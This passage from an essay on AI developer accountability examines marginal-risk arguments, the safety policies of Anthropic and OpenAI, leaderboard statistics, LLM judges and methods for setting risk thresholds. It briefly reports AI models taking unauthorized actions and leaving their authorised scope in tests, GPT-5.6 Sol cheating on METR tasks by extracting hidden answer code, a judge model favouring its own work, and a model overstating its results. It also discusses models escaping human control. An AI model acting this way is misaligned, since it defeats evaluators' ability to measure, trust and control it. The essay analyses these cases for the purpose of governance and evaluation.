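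Accidents are a clearer case, because they increase with the number of people exposed. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to 1 user in 10,000, and a second company releases an equally faulty chatbot to the same number of new users, twice as many people get dangerous advice. Developers can't excuse this kind of harm by saying that a rival's product is just as bad. The risk of losing control of an AI system also adds up. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance of an escape, and two escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

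It is easier to defend the EU Code's exemption from theft protection for models less capable than one that anyone can download. The developer can test the downloadable model directly, which it often can't do with a competitor's closed model. And nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a world without the open model is no longer an option. A competitor could still withdraw a closed model or protect it better.

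The exemption is imperfect, since a model that is weaker overall may be better at one dangerous task. It also covers only theft. Williams and colleagues think the Code leaves unclear whether developers may also use competitors as a baseline for safety risks.

### Three developers with the same excuse

A developer that is likely to cause a disaster can still correctly calculate that it adds little to the overall risk. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of causing a disaster, and that these chances are independent. If two go ahead, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If the third joins them, it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The third developer can truthfully report that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk.

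| Developers that go ahead | Total risk if each has an 80% chance | Added by the last one | Total risk if each has a 1% chance | Added by the last one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 80% | 80 points | 1% | 1 point |
| 2 | 96% | 16 points | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 2.97% | 0.98 points |

All three developers can use the same excuse, whatever order they start in, because each can treat the other two as the baseline. Together they acknowledge 9.6 percentage points of risk and leave 89.6 points that none of them counts as its own, even though each developer, judged separately, has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

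The excuse also gets stronger as the danger grows. When each developer's risk is 1%, the third adds almost 1 percentage point to the overall risk, so comparing it with its rivals hides very little of its risk. When each developer's risk is 33%, the third adds about 15 points, and at 80% it adds only 3.2. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but they probably aren't, because real developers use similar technology. If the same flaw would make all their systems fail, the third would add even less.

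Courts have dealt with this reasoning before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure in its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

### Whether holding back would change anything

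The best reply is that a single developer can't choose 0%. It can only choose between 96% and 99.2%, and if it has something to offer the world, it may think that justifies the extra 3.2 points. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that going ahead could make the world safer than pausing. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

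That is possible, but if the third developer in the example has an 80% chance of causing a disaster itself, its presence has to cut each rival's risk from 80% to about 55% before the total falls below 96%. If its own risk is only 10%, it has to cut each rival's risk by just over 1 point. The argument for staying in the race is therefore much stronger for a safe developer than for a dangerous one. A developer has to estimate its own absolute risk to know which it is, and can't rely on a comparison with its rivals.

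The reply also assumes that rivals will act the same way whatever this developer does. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this effect a Race to the Top. If he is right, a developer that holds back or lowers its safeguards may persuade others to do the same. An estimate of marginal risk that treats rivals' behavior as fixed leaves out this influence.

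### What developers have promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risks below acceptable levels. A clause about competitors had already weakened this promise before version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced it. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it originally defined as those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

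In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay until it has one or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic will then delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

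Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The total risk may well be highest then, and holding back would set Anthropic back the most. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the change on these grounds. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

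GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older promise gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

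Under the new policy, Anthropic still commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and partly relies on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that affected its decision. When marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. The public could therefore learn that Anthropic considers the total risk high and is going ahead because of what its competitors are doing.

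Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, without changing these two commitments. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where the two commitments don't apply. This is a statement of intent and sets no level of risk at which Anthropic would have to act.

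The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* added a marginal-risk clause. It allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. This prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the other developer's level, but if that developer has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more.

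In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the framework further, but it did not say whether it would keep the clause.

### What developers have done

Both companies have since held models back. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

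This is close to what supporters of a fixed limit recommend. OpenAI rejected a candidate because of the model's own behaviour, and its stated reason did not depend on how competitors' models behaved. But OpenAI had less to lose by refusing than a company with only one product would, because it could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of Anthropic's next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident caused this delay, that smaller-scale research continues,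 and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security work has not progressed enough by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition leaves a developer no choice, since they show that a leading company can refuse a model for weeks or months and stay in business. But neither company is stopping, as Axios wrote in September, and the decisions are weaker evidence about what a company would do if meeting its limit took two years and a rival was about to overtake it.

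### How governments could restore the option

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These are different reasons for going ahead. If a pause is infeasible, it isn't an option, and leaving it off the list doesn't show whether AI development is acceptable. Calling a pause undesirable treats it as an option and ranks it below going ahead, which is the kind of judgment the comparative view requires.

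Amodei fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which matters mainly if they don't pause too. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely, and those reasons for building it would apply even if everyone paused. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build AI safely.

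Only someone with authority over every developer can choose a pause that includes all of them. In the example of the three developers, one company can choose between a total risk of 96% and 99.2%, while a government with authority over all three can also choose 0%. A regulator that accepted each company's estimate of its marginal risk would give up the option of pausing all three, which no single company has.

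*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from GovAI, would have developers create the option themselves. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so a developer could ignore that pressure, keep working, and gain from the others' pause.

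The companies increasingly look to governments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (June 2026) reported that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that OpenAI thinks democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. Amodei now proposes a US law that, according to UA.News, would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The regulator could then reject every American candidate but not a foreign one, which would require an agreement with other countries.

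## Whether a ranking shows how good the ranked systems are

The hospital network checked summaries against patients' records and counted the errors, so it knows that Tool A exceeds the limit. It could have chosen a tool much faster by showing doctors two summaries of the same hospital stay and asking which they preferred. Arena's ratings come from votes of this kind. They have no fixed zero because of the formula used to calculate them.

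### How votes become scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system *i* a score *a*ᵢ, and uses the scores to predict how often one system will beat another:

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*a*ᵢ) / (exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*a*ⱼ))

Here exp(*a*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *a*. Two systems with equal scores each win half the time, and the larger the gap, the more often the higher scorer wins. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) calls the scores latent, because nobody observes them directly. Software infers them by searching for the scores that make the actual votes most likely.

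Suppose the doctors' votes give Tool C a score of 0, Tool B 0.5 and Tool A 1. Subtracting 3 from every score changes none of the predictions:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of scores | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Second set of scores | −2 | −2.5 | −3 | 62% | 62% | 73% |

Adding any constant *c* to every score multiplies each term in the formula by exp(*c*), which then cancels:

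exp(*a*ᵢ + *c*) / (exp(*a*ᵢ + *c*) + exp(*a*ⱼ + *c*)) = exp(*a*ᵢ) / (exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*a*ⱼ))

Both sets of scores therefore fit any collection of votes equally well. A million more votes would measure the gaps more precisely but would not help anyone choose between the two sets.

Whoever runs a leaderboard has to set the overall level of its scores by convention. Arena uses a scale borrowed from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon therefore meant it should win about 51% of the votes that named a winner, and would have meant the same if both scores had been 1,000 points lower. Arena now also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could have, given the statistical uncertainty. This helps readers judge how far to trust the order, but it doesn't show how good the models are.

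Even the gaps between scores depend on the assumption that one score per model is enough to predict all its results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that this assumption fails in Arena's votes when two models are similar, so the same gap doesn't always mean the same odds of winning.

### Adding a contestant of known quality

Including a system of known quality can give the ranking a reference point. The network could add summaries from Tool R, which the neighbouring hospital group has accepted, and set R's score at 0. A positive score would then mean that doctors prefer that tool to an acceptable one more than half the time. If all the candidates were poor, even the best would probably score below 0.

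But a tool can win most of its comparisons and still make serious errors in some of the rest. Suppose doctors compare 1,000 of Tool D's summaries with R's and prefer D's in 600 cases because it writes more clearly. D's score is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Of the 400 summaries that lose, 50 contain a serious error, which is 5% of all D's summaries and 50 times the network's limit.

Tool E could also win 600 comparisons and lose the other 400 only because its sentences are slightly too long. D and E would get the same score, since a vote records only which summary was better, not by how much. Nebel's rule, that anything better than an acceptable thing is also acceptable, doesn't show that D is acceptable, because D can win more often than R without making fewer serious errors.

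The example also assumes that doctors notice the errors. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that Arena's users often don't. They studied mathematical questions with a definite answer, had two language models mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 questions on which the two agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. Voters went wrong on calculations that needed precision, such as taxes and discount rates. Some of the marks may be wrong, since language models gave them. Voters could at least see the wrong sums on the screen, but a doctor reading a summary without the patient's record may have no way to tell that an allergy is missing.

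### Counting the votes for "both are bad"

Arena's users can vote for either answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The last choice contains information about how good the answers are, because the voter is saying that neither was good enough.

The usual scoring discards that information. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) says that the paper introducing Chatbot Arena (Arena's original name) counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. A user wrote in *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the website Hugging Face, that "Tie" and "Both are bad" votes had the same effect on scores. This is the user's account, not Arena's, and the method may have changed since. The user suggested counting a "both are bad" vote as a loss to an imaginary perfect AI.

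*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) uses an imaginary bad model instead and fixes its score at 0. The lower the scores of two real models, the more likely voters are to call both bad. A simplified version without ties shows how this brings back the missing level. Each comparison becomes a contest between three models, and the bad one has a strength of exp(0) = 1:

*P*(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*a*ⱼ))

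When doctors compare Tools A and C, the first set of scores in the table (1 and 0) predicts that they will call both tools bad 21% of the time, and the second set (−2 and −3) predicts 84%. Ordinary votes could not distinguish the two sets, but a few dozen votes with the "both bad" option probably could.

Such votes are common on Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that 17.0% of the votes it examined were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. In the data that Jung and colleagues used, from April to July 2025, the two together made up 27.5%.

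The 17.0% figure leaves out bad answers that lost to good ones, because those count only as losses, so it isn't the share of answers that voters thought bad. If each answer had the same chance of being bad, independently of the other answer in its pair, that chance would be about 41%, since 0.41 × 0.41 is roughly 0.17. The true share is lower if both models tend to answer the same hard requests badly, and higher if voters who dislike both answers often pick a winner anyway.

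The share of "both are bad" votes is also rising. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests whether changes in prompts, models and the website account for the rise, and attributes the remainder to voters' higher standards. Any change that the study failed to measure, such as requests that are harder in some subtle way, would therefore be counted as higher standards. But if the explanation is right, the imaginary bad model improves every year, and a real model whose answers stay the same will get a falling score.

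The hospital might welcome a rising standard. But a doctor who calls two summaries bad may be objecting to their style, and the network would still have to decide how many such votes are too many.

### How the order changes with the request

A ranking can also give a buyer the wrong order. Jung and colleagues analysed 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models and sorted the prompts by topic. About 30% were about programming and software, which suggests that developers are over-represented among the voters. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, although the replies often barely differed.

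The researchers then compared the ranking for each topic with the overall ranking, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. The correlation was above 0.93 for questions about home maintenance and about servers and storage, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

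An overall ranking is therefore an average whose weights depend on what visitors happened to ask. A hospital that wants structured records turned into accurate text could easily pick the wrong model by relying on it. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose topics, weight them and read example prompts. Ten practitioners tried it, and several found that broad topics that had looked relevant included requests their own users would never make. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it came from too few votes.

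Choosing the right topics improves the ranking but doesn't show how good the models are, because the interface still uses win rates. Someone could find the best model for medical questions this way without learning whether any of the models answers them safely.

### Nine models, three judges and one pass mark

Asking judges for marks instead of preferences doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *K-Bench* (August 2026), Brueckner, Patel and colleagues tested nine models on real requests that users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research assistant for scientists. They drew 200 sessions at random and dropped 22 because at least one model had refused the task. For each of the remaining 178, every model received the user's first message, any attached files and the same tools, which produced 1,602 runs.

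Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) judged every run. The researchers hid which model had done the work, but the judges could open the files from each run. The judges gave each run an overall mark from 0 to 10 and separate marks for qualities such as scientific accuracy and honesty. An 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

The judges largely agreed on the order. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.955. But their average marks across all runs were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38, and the difference mattered for the models near the pass mark.

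| Model | Marked by GPT-5.6 Sol | Marked by Qwen3.8 Max | Marked by Grok 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 | 8.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | 7.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.17 | 7.71 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.15 | 7.81 | 7.54 | 7.17 |
| Number of the nine models at 8 or above | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When the three judges' marks are averaged, only GPT-5.6 Sol scores 8 or above, and the 95% confidence interval for its average runs from 7.80 to 8.23, so even that result is uncertain. No single judge put exactly one model at 8 or above. A laboratory that required an average of 8 could therefore shortlist no models, one or two, depending on whose marks it used.

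The judges also disagreed about first place, despite the high value of *W*. All three put the same four models last, in the same order, which raises *W*. But GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, while the other two judges preferred Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge overall but was less strict with its own work. After allowing for its general strictness, Brueckner and colleagues estimated that it favoured itself by 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models' average scores. They therefore treat first place as unresolved.

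They also compared the models in pairs, using the same judge and task for both models in each pair, and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. If a judge takes a point off everything, both runs lose a point and the comparison is unaffected. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but removing the effect of the judge's strictness also removes information about how good the models are in absolute terms.

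The researchers set the average of these scores to zero, so each score depends on which other models took part. Grok 4.5 scored +0.54, above average. If the three weakest models had been left out and the gaps between the rest had stayed the same, it would have scored about −0.27.

Averages hide failures here, as they do in the hospital example. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged just over 8, but a majority of judges thought the user would be fully satisfied with only 71% of its runs. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 75%, but judges said it had overstated its results in 33% of assessments, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A scientist who can't easily check the work may care more about the difference in overstatement.

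All the authors work for K-Dense. The nine models come from other companies and ran without K-Dense's software, so K-Dense may benefit if readers conclude that a model alone is not enough. It also keeps the requests private, so outsiders can't run new models on them.

A more serious limitation is that no human marked any of the runs and no scientist attempted the tasks for comparison, so nobody knows what standard of work an expert would have given an 8. Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge this and present the ranking as their reproducible result. Even if the three judges had agreed more closely, they could all have been too generous. Human experts would have to set the mark, as they do for professional exams.

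Direct comparison has an advantage in telling similar answers apart. In experiments described in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model marked answers one at a time and gave identical marks to 67% of pairs. The researchers then showed it both answers together. In 3,662 pairs that it had marked the same although one answer was better by the reference standard, it almost always chose one, and was right 78.5% of the time. A direct comparison could therefore help a hospital choose between two tools with similar marks.

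### When an absolute score depends on the scoring rule

Absolute evaluations can also produce very different results depending on how evaluators score them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

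| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit by the standard method and above it by the other two estimates.

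METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones. METR thus used a comparison to reach an absolute verdict, which is sound only if those existing models were far enough below the threshold. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

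Rankings have this problem too, because a scoring rule that counts cheating as success favours the models that cheat most. But evaluators can state their scoring rule so that readers can judge whether it suits their purpose. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could do to a computer system has reason to look at the cheating itself, since finding and exploiting a bug takes skill.

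The hospital's figure of 4 errors per 1,000 likewise depends on what the network counts as serious. If the definition left out mistakes that any pharmacist would catch, Tool A's rate might fall to 2. The network can still compare that rate with a limit that uses the same definition, but it can't compare a Bradley–Terry score with such a limit, wherever it sets the scale's zero.

### How practitioners read benchmark scores

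For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who work with AI models in the United States in September 2024, including academics, engineers, policy researchers and a nurse. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as evidence of how good a model was in absolute terms, even though a benchmark scores each model separately.

A higher score was often enough for academics, since they wanted to show that a new method improved on earlier ones. Interviewees who worked on products or policy needed more, because their decisions affected the public. One policy researcher wanted an "understanding of the absolute capabilities, rather than the relative capabilities". A software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark, and a colleague in the same field said he got nervous when people proposed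 it.

One engineer doubted that scores were a good basis even for comparing models. He compared them to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier.

A bad result also carried more weight than a good one, since a sharp fall in a model's score could stop its development, but a high score rarely got a model approved. The interviewees thus used benchmarks much as the hospital could use a reference tool, as a quick check for stopping a clearly worse update.

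The sample was small, the researchers found some of the participants through their own contacts, and models have changed a great deal since. But the interviewees mainly complained that a benchmark's tasks differ from the work a model would actually do, and a more capable model doesn't remove that difference. A researcher who evaluated medical models said multiple-choice scores did not reflect how the models performed in clinical settings. Several interviewees had built their own tests for their particular tasks, and people in every group still wanted humans to try the models as well.

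## How a threshold of acceptability is set

The hospital network's limit of 1 serious error per 1,000 summaries has so far been a placeholder for whatever threshold a sound method would produce. People can set such a threshold by calculating it from the harm they are willing to tolerate, asking experts where to set the pass mark, or writing a general rule and leaving someone to negotiate the details.

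### Working back from harm

Suppose the chosen tool will write summaries for the whole network, 200,000 a year, instead of the 5,000 a month in earlier examples. A review of past cases suggests that 1 serious error in 20 harms a patient, and the board decides that errors in summaries should harm at most 10 patients a year. If *H* is the number of patients harmed that the board will tolerate, *N* the number of summaries and *h* the chance that a serious error does harm, the limit is:

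*L* = *H* / (*N* × *h*) = 10 / (200,000 × 0.05) = 1 per 1,000

At this volume, the staff's 6 errors per 1,000 harm 60 patients a year, and Tool A's 4 would harm 40.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of *h*. If 1 error in 10 does harm, the limit falls to 0.5 per 1,000, and if only 1 in 50 does, it rises to 2.5. The review looked at errors made by people, and a tool's errors may be harder for a family doctor to spot, in which case a larger share of them will do harm.

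The limit also depends on volume. At 5,000 summaries a month, a cap of 10 harmed patients a year would allow 3.3 errors per 1,000 summaries, so a smaller network could expose each patient to more than three times the risk. To avoid this, the board could limit the risk to each patient instead of the total. Ten patients harmed per 200,000 summaries is 1 in 20,000, which gives a limit of 1 error per 1,000 at any volume. But then a network producing 2 million summaries a year could harm 100 patients a year and still comply.

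Neither version explains why the board chose 10. No measurement could have supplied that number.

### Limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has published figures of this kind for the risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggested that a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for everyone.

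Between the upper and lower figures, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this rule, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed in an underground collapse.

Suppose the network finds a tool that meets the limit, with 0.9 errors per 1,000, and would harm 9 patients a year. An automatic allergy check would prevent 3 of these cases, and the network values preventing each one at £20,000, for a total of £60,000. If the check costs £30,000 a year, the network should buy it. If it costs £90,000, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it, but ALARP would probably still require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If it costs £900,000, the network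 could refuse. HSE has never fixed a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so the cases in between are open to argument.

ALARP also stops people from treating the limit as a target. A tool that makes 0.9 errors is not good enough if a cheap change would reduce that number to 0.6.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

HSE can draw on long records of accidents, but nobody has records of catastrophes caused by advanced AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way for developers to reason from tolerable harm without such records. A risk threshold limits how likely and severe a harm may be, while a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model's developer has to add safeguards. Developers generally use capability thresholds, which do not show how much risk they are accepting.

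Under this proposal, the developer first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to the eventual harm. The developer uses the model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it.

For example, suppose AI is allowed to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that somebody carries out a certain kind of attack. Analysts believe that 100 people try each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI, so the yearly chance without AI is about 0.1%. AI would therefore reach the limit if it doubled each attacker's chance. The developer can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, find out how capable a model must be to double their success rate, and set the capability threshold a little below that.

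If the analysts then decide that 1,000 people try each year, the yearly chance of a successful attack without AI is about 1%, and AI can be allowed to raise each attacker's chance of success by only a tenth. The capability threshold must therefore be much lower, even though nobody has learned anything new about the model.

Koessler and colleagues think this unreliability is the main argument against risk thresholds. They add that a company that has to stay below a threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate. In favour of thresholds, they argue that a company that has written down in advance how much risk it will tolerate will find it harder to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently, and replace its safeguards with better ones as long as the risk stays below the threshold.

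They conclude that developers should use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them, and should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This seems right for a risk model as fragile as the one in the example. That model is still useful for identifying which assumption matters most.

They don't propose a level of acceptable risk. Whoever sets one has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to set it.

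### Putting the uncertainty into the model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests building the risk model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and each arrow shows that one node influences another. Each node has a set of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, software recalculates the others.

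Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. The nodes include how well AI writes and how well email filters work, and the final node is whether an employee opens the email. The probabilities can come from model tests, records of past attacks and expert estimates. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on fully automated AI phishing emails, about the same as for emails written by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing emails was 12%.

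A small calculation with those two figures shows how such a network behaves. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing emails and filters let through 1 in 10 of every kind. The chance that an email leads to a click is:

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 3.3%

If AI gets better at evading filters, so that 2 in 10 of its emails get through, the chance rises to 6%. An analyst can then see that better filters would help and track the risk against a limit of, say, 5%.

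But the network can't show why the limit should be 5%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the definition of intolerable risk a "societal, not statistical, challenge". They also say that no standard method exists for turning a model's test results into probabilities, and that nobody can check the network against data on intolerable outcomes because none exist. Their main achievement is to show how to break a vague threshold into parts that people can measure or argue about separately, though they don't present a finished threshold.

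### Asking experts for a pass mark

Professional exam boards usually base the pass mark on a candidate's competence rather than on potential harm. In a method that the American psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, a panel of experts imagines a minimally competent candidate, who only just deserves to pass. Each expert estimates the chance that this person would answer each question correctly, then adds up the estimates.

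Suppose a test for people who write discharge summaries has five tasks worth one mark each:

| Task | One judge's estimate | Tool A's result |
|---|---|---|
| Record the patient's allergies | 0.9 | Wrong |
| List the current medicines | 0.8 | Right |
| State the main diagnosis | 0.7 | Right |
| Explain a change of dose | 0.6 | Right |
| Plan the follow-up care | 0.5 | Right |
| Total | 3.5 | 4 |

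This judge's cut score is 3.5 out of 5. If a second judge's estimates add up to 2.9, the average is 3.2. Panels often look at how real candidates did, discuss where the judges' estimates differ, and estimate again.

The judges' task is difficult because they must imagine a person and assign probabilities to what that person would do. In 1993 a panel of the US National Academy of Education called the method fundamentally flawed for this reason. The method's defenders reply that trained judges who see real results produce reasonably consistent cut scores, and many licensing bodies still use it.

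The total mark is also a less reliable summary of a language model's ability than of a person's. Tool A passes with 4 marks even though it failed the task that the judge thought almost any competent person would get right. This pattern is rare among people, because someone who can explain a change of dose can nearly always copy an allergy from the record. A language model can do hard things well and easy things badly, so it may pass despite a dangerous weakness.

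Exam designers also tend to leave out anything that every human candidate can do. A medical exam, for example, doesn't test whether the candidate will invent a patient's test results. A tool with a blind spot may also repeat the same mistake across the whole network, whereas a weak doctor harms only their own patients.

AI developers have nevertheless borrowed human pass marks. When Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam in 2022, the company noted that this was above the approximate pass mark of 60%. Doctors can also set standards for AI directly. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors helped write the criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations and decided how much each criterion counted. But the test has no pass mark, so the doctors did not decide what score would be acceptable.

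To use Angoff's method for Tool A, a panel would have to imagine a minimally acceptable tool, and few judges have seen enough tools to do so. Setting a minimum for each task would be safer, because a good diagnosis couldn't make up for an omitted allergy. The panel would then need to know how much harm an omitted allergy does, which brings it back to the first method.

### Carrying a pass mark from one year to the next

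Exam papers vary in difficulty, so a pass mark that was right last year may be wrong this year. Comparative judgement is one way to adjust it. Judges compare pairs of candidates' scripts and choose the better one in each pair. Software then turns these choices into scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. If all the scripts came from this year, the scores would only be relative to one another, like Arena's. The organisers therefore include scripts from last year whose pass or fail results they already know.

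Suppose last year's pass mark was 60, and scripts with that mark score 0.2 on the common scale. If scripts with 56 marks score 0.2 this year, this year's paper was harder, so the pass mark becomes 56.

Small errors on the scale can matter a great deal. If 10 marks are worth 0.5 on the scale, a script 10 marks better wins only 62% of its comparisons. An uncertainty of 0.15 in the position of this year's scripts then makes the pass mark uncertain by 3 marks either way, and many candidates may have marks in that range. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, piloted comparative judgement in 2018 and 2019 to see whether it could add to the statistics and examiners' opinions that exam boards already use to set grade boundaries.

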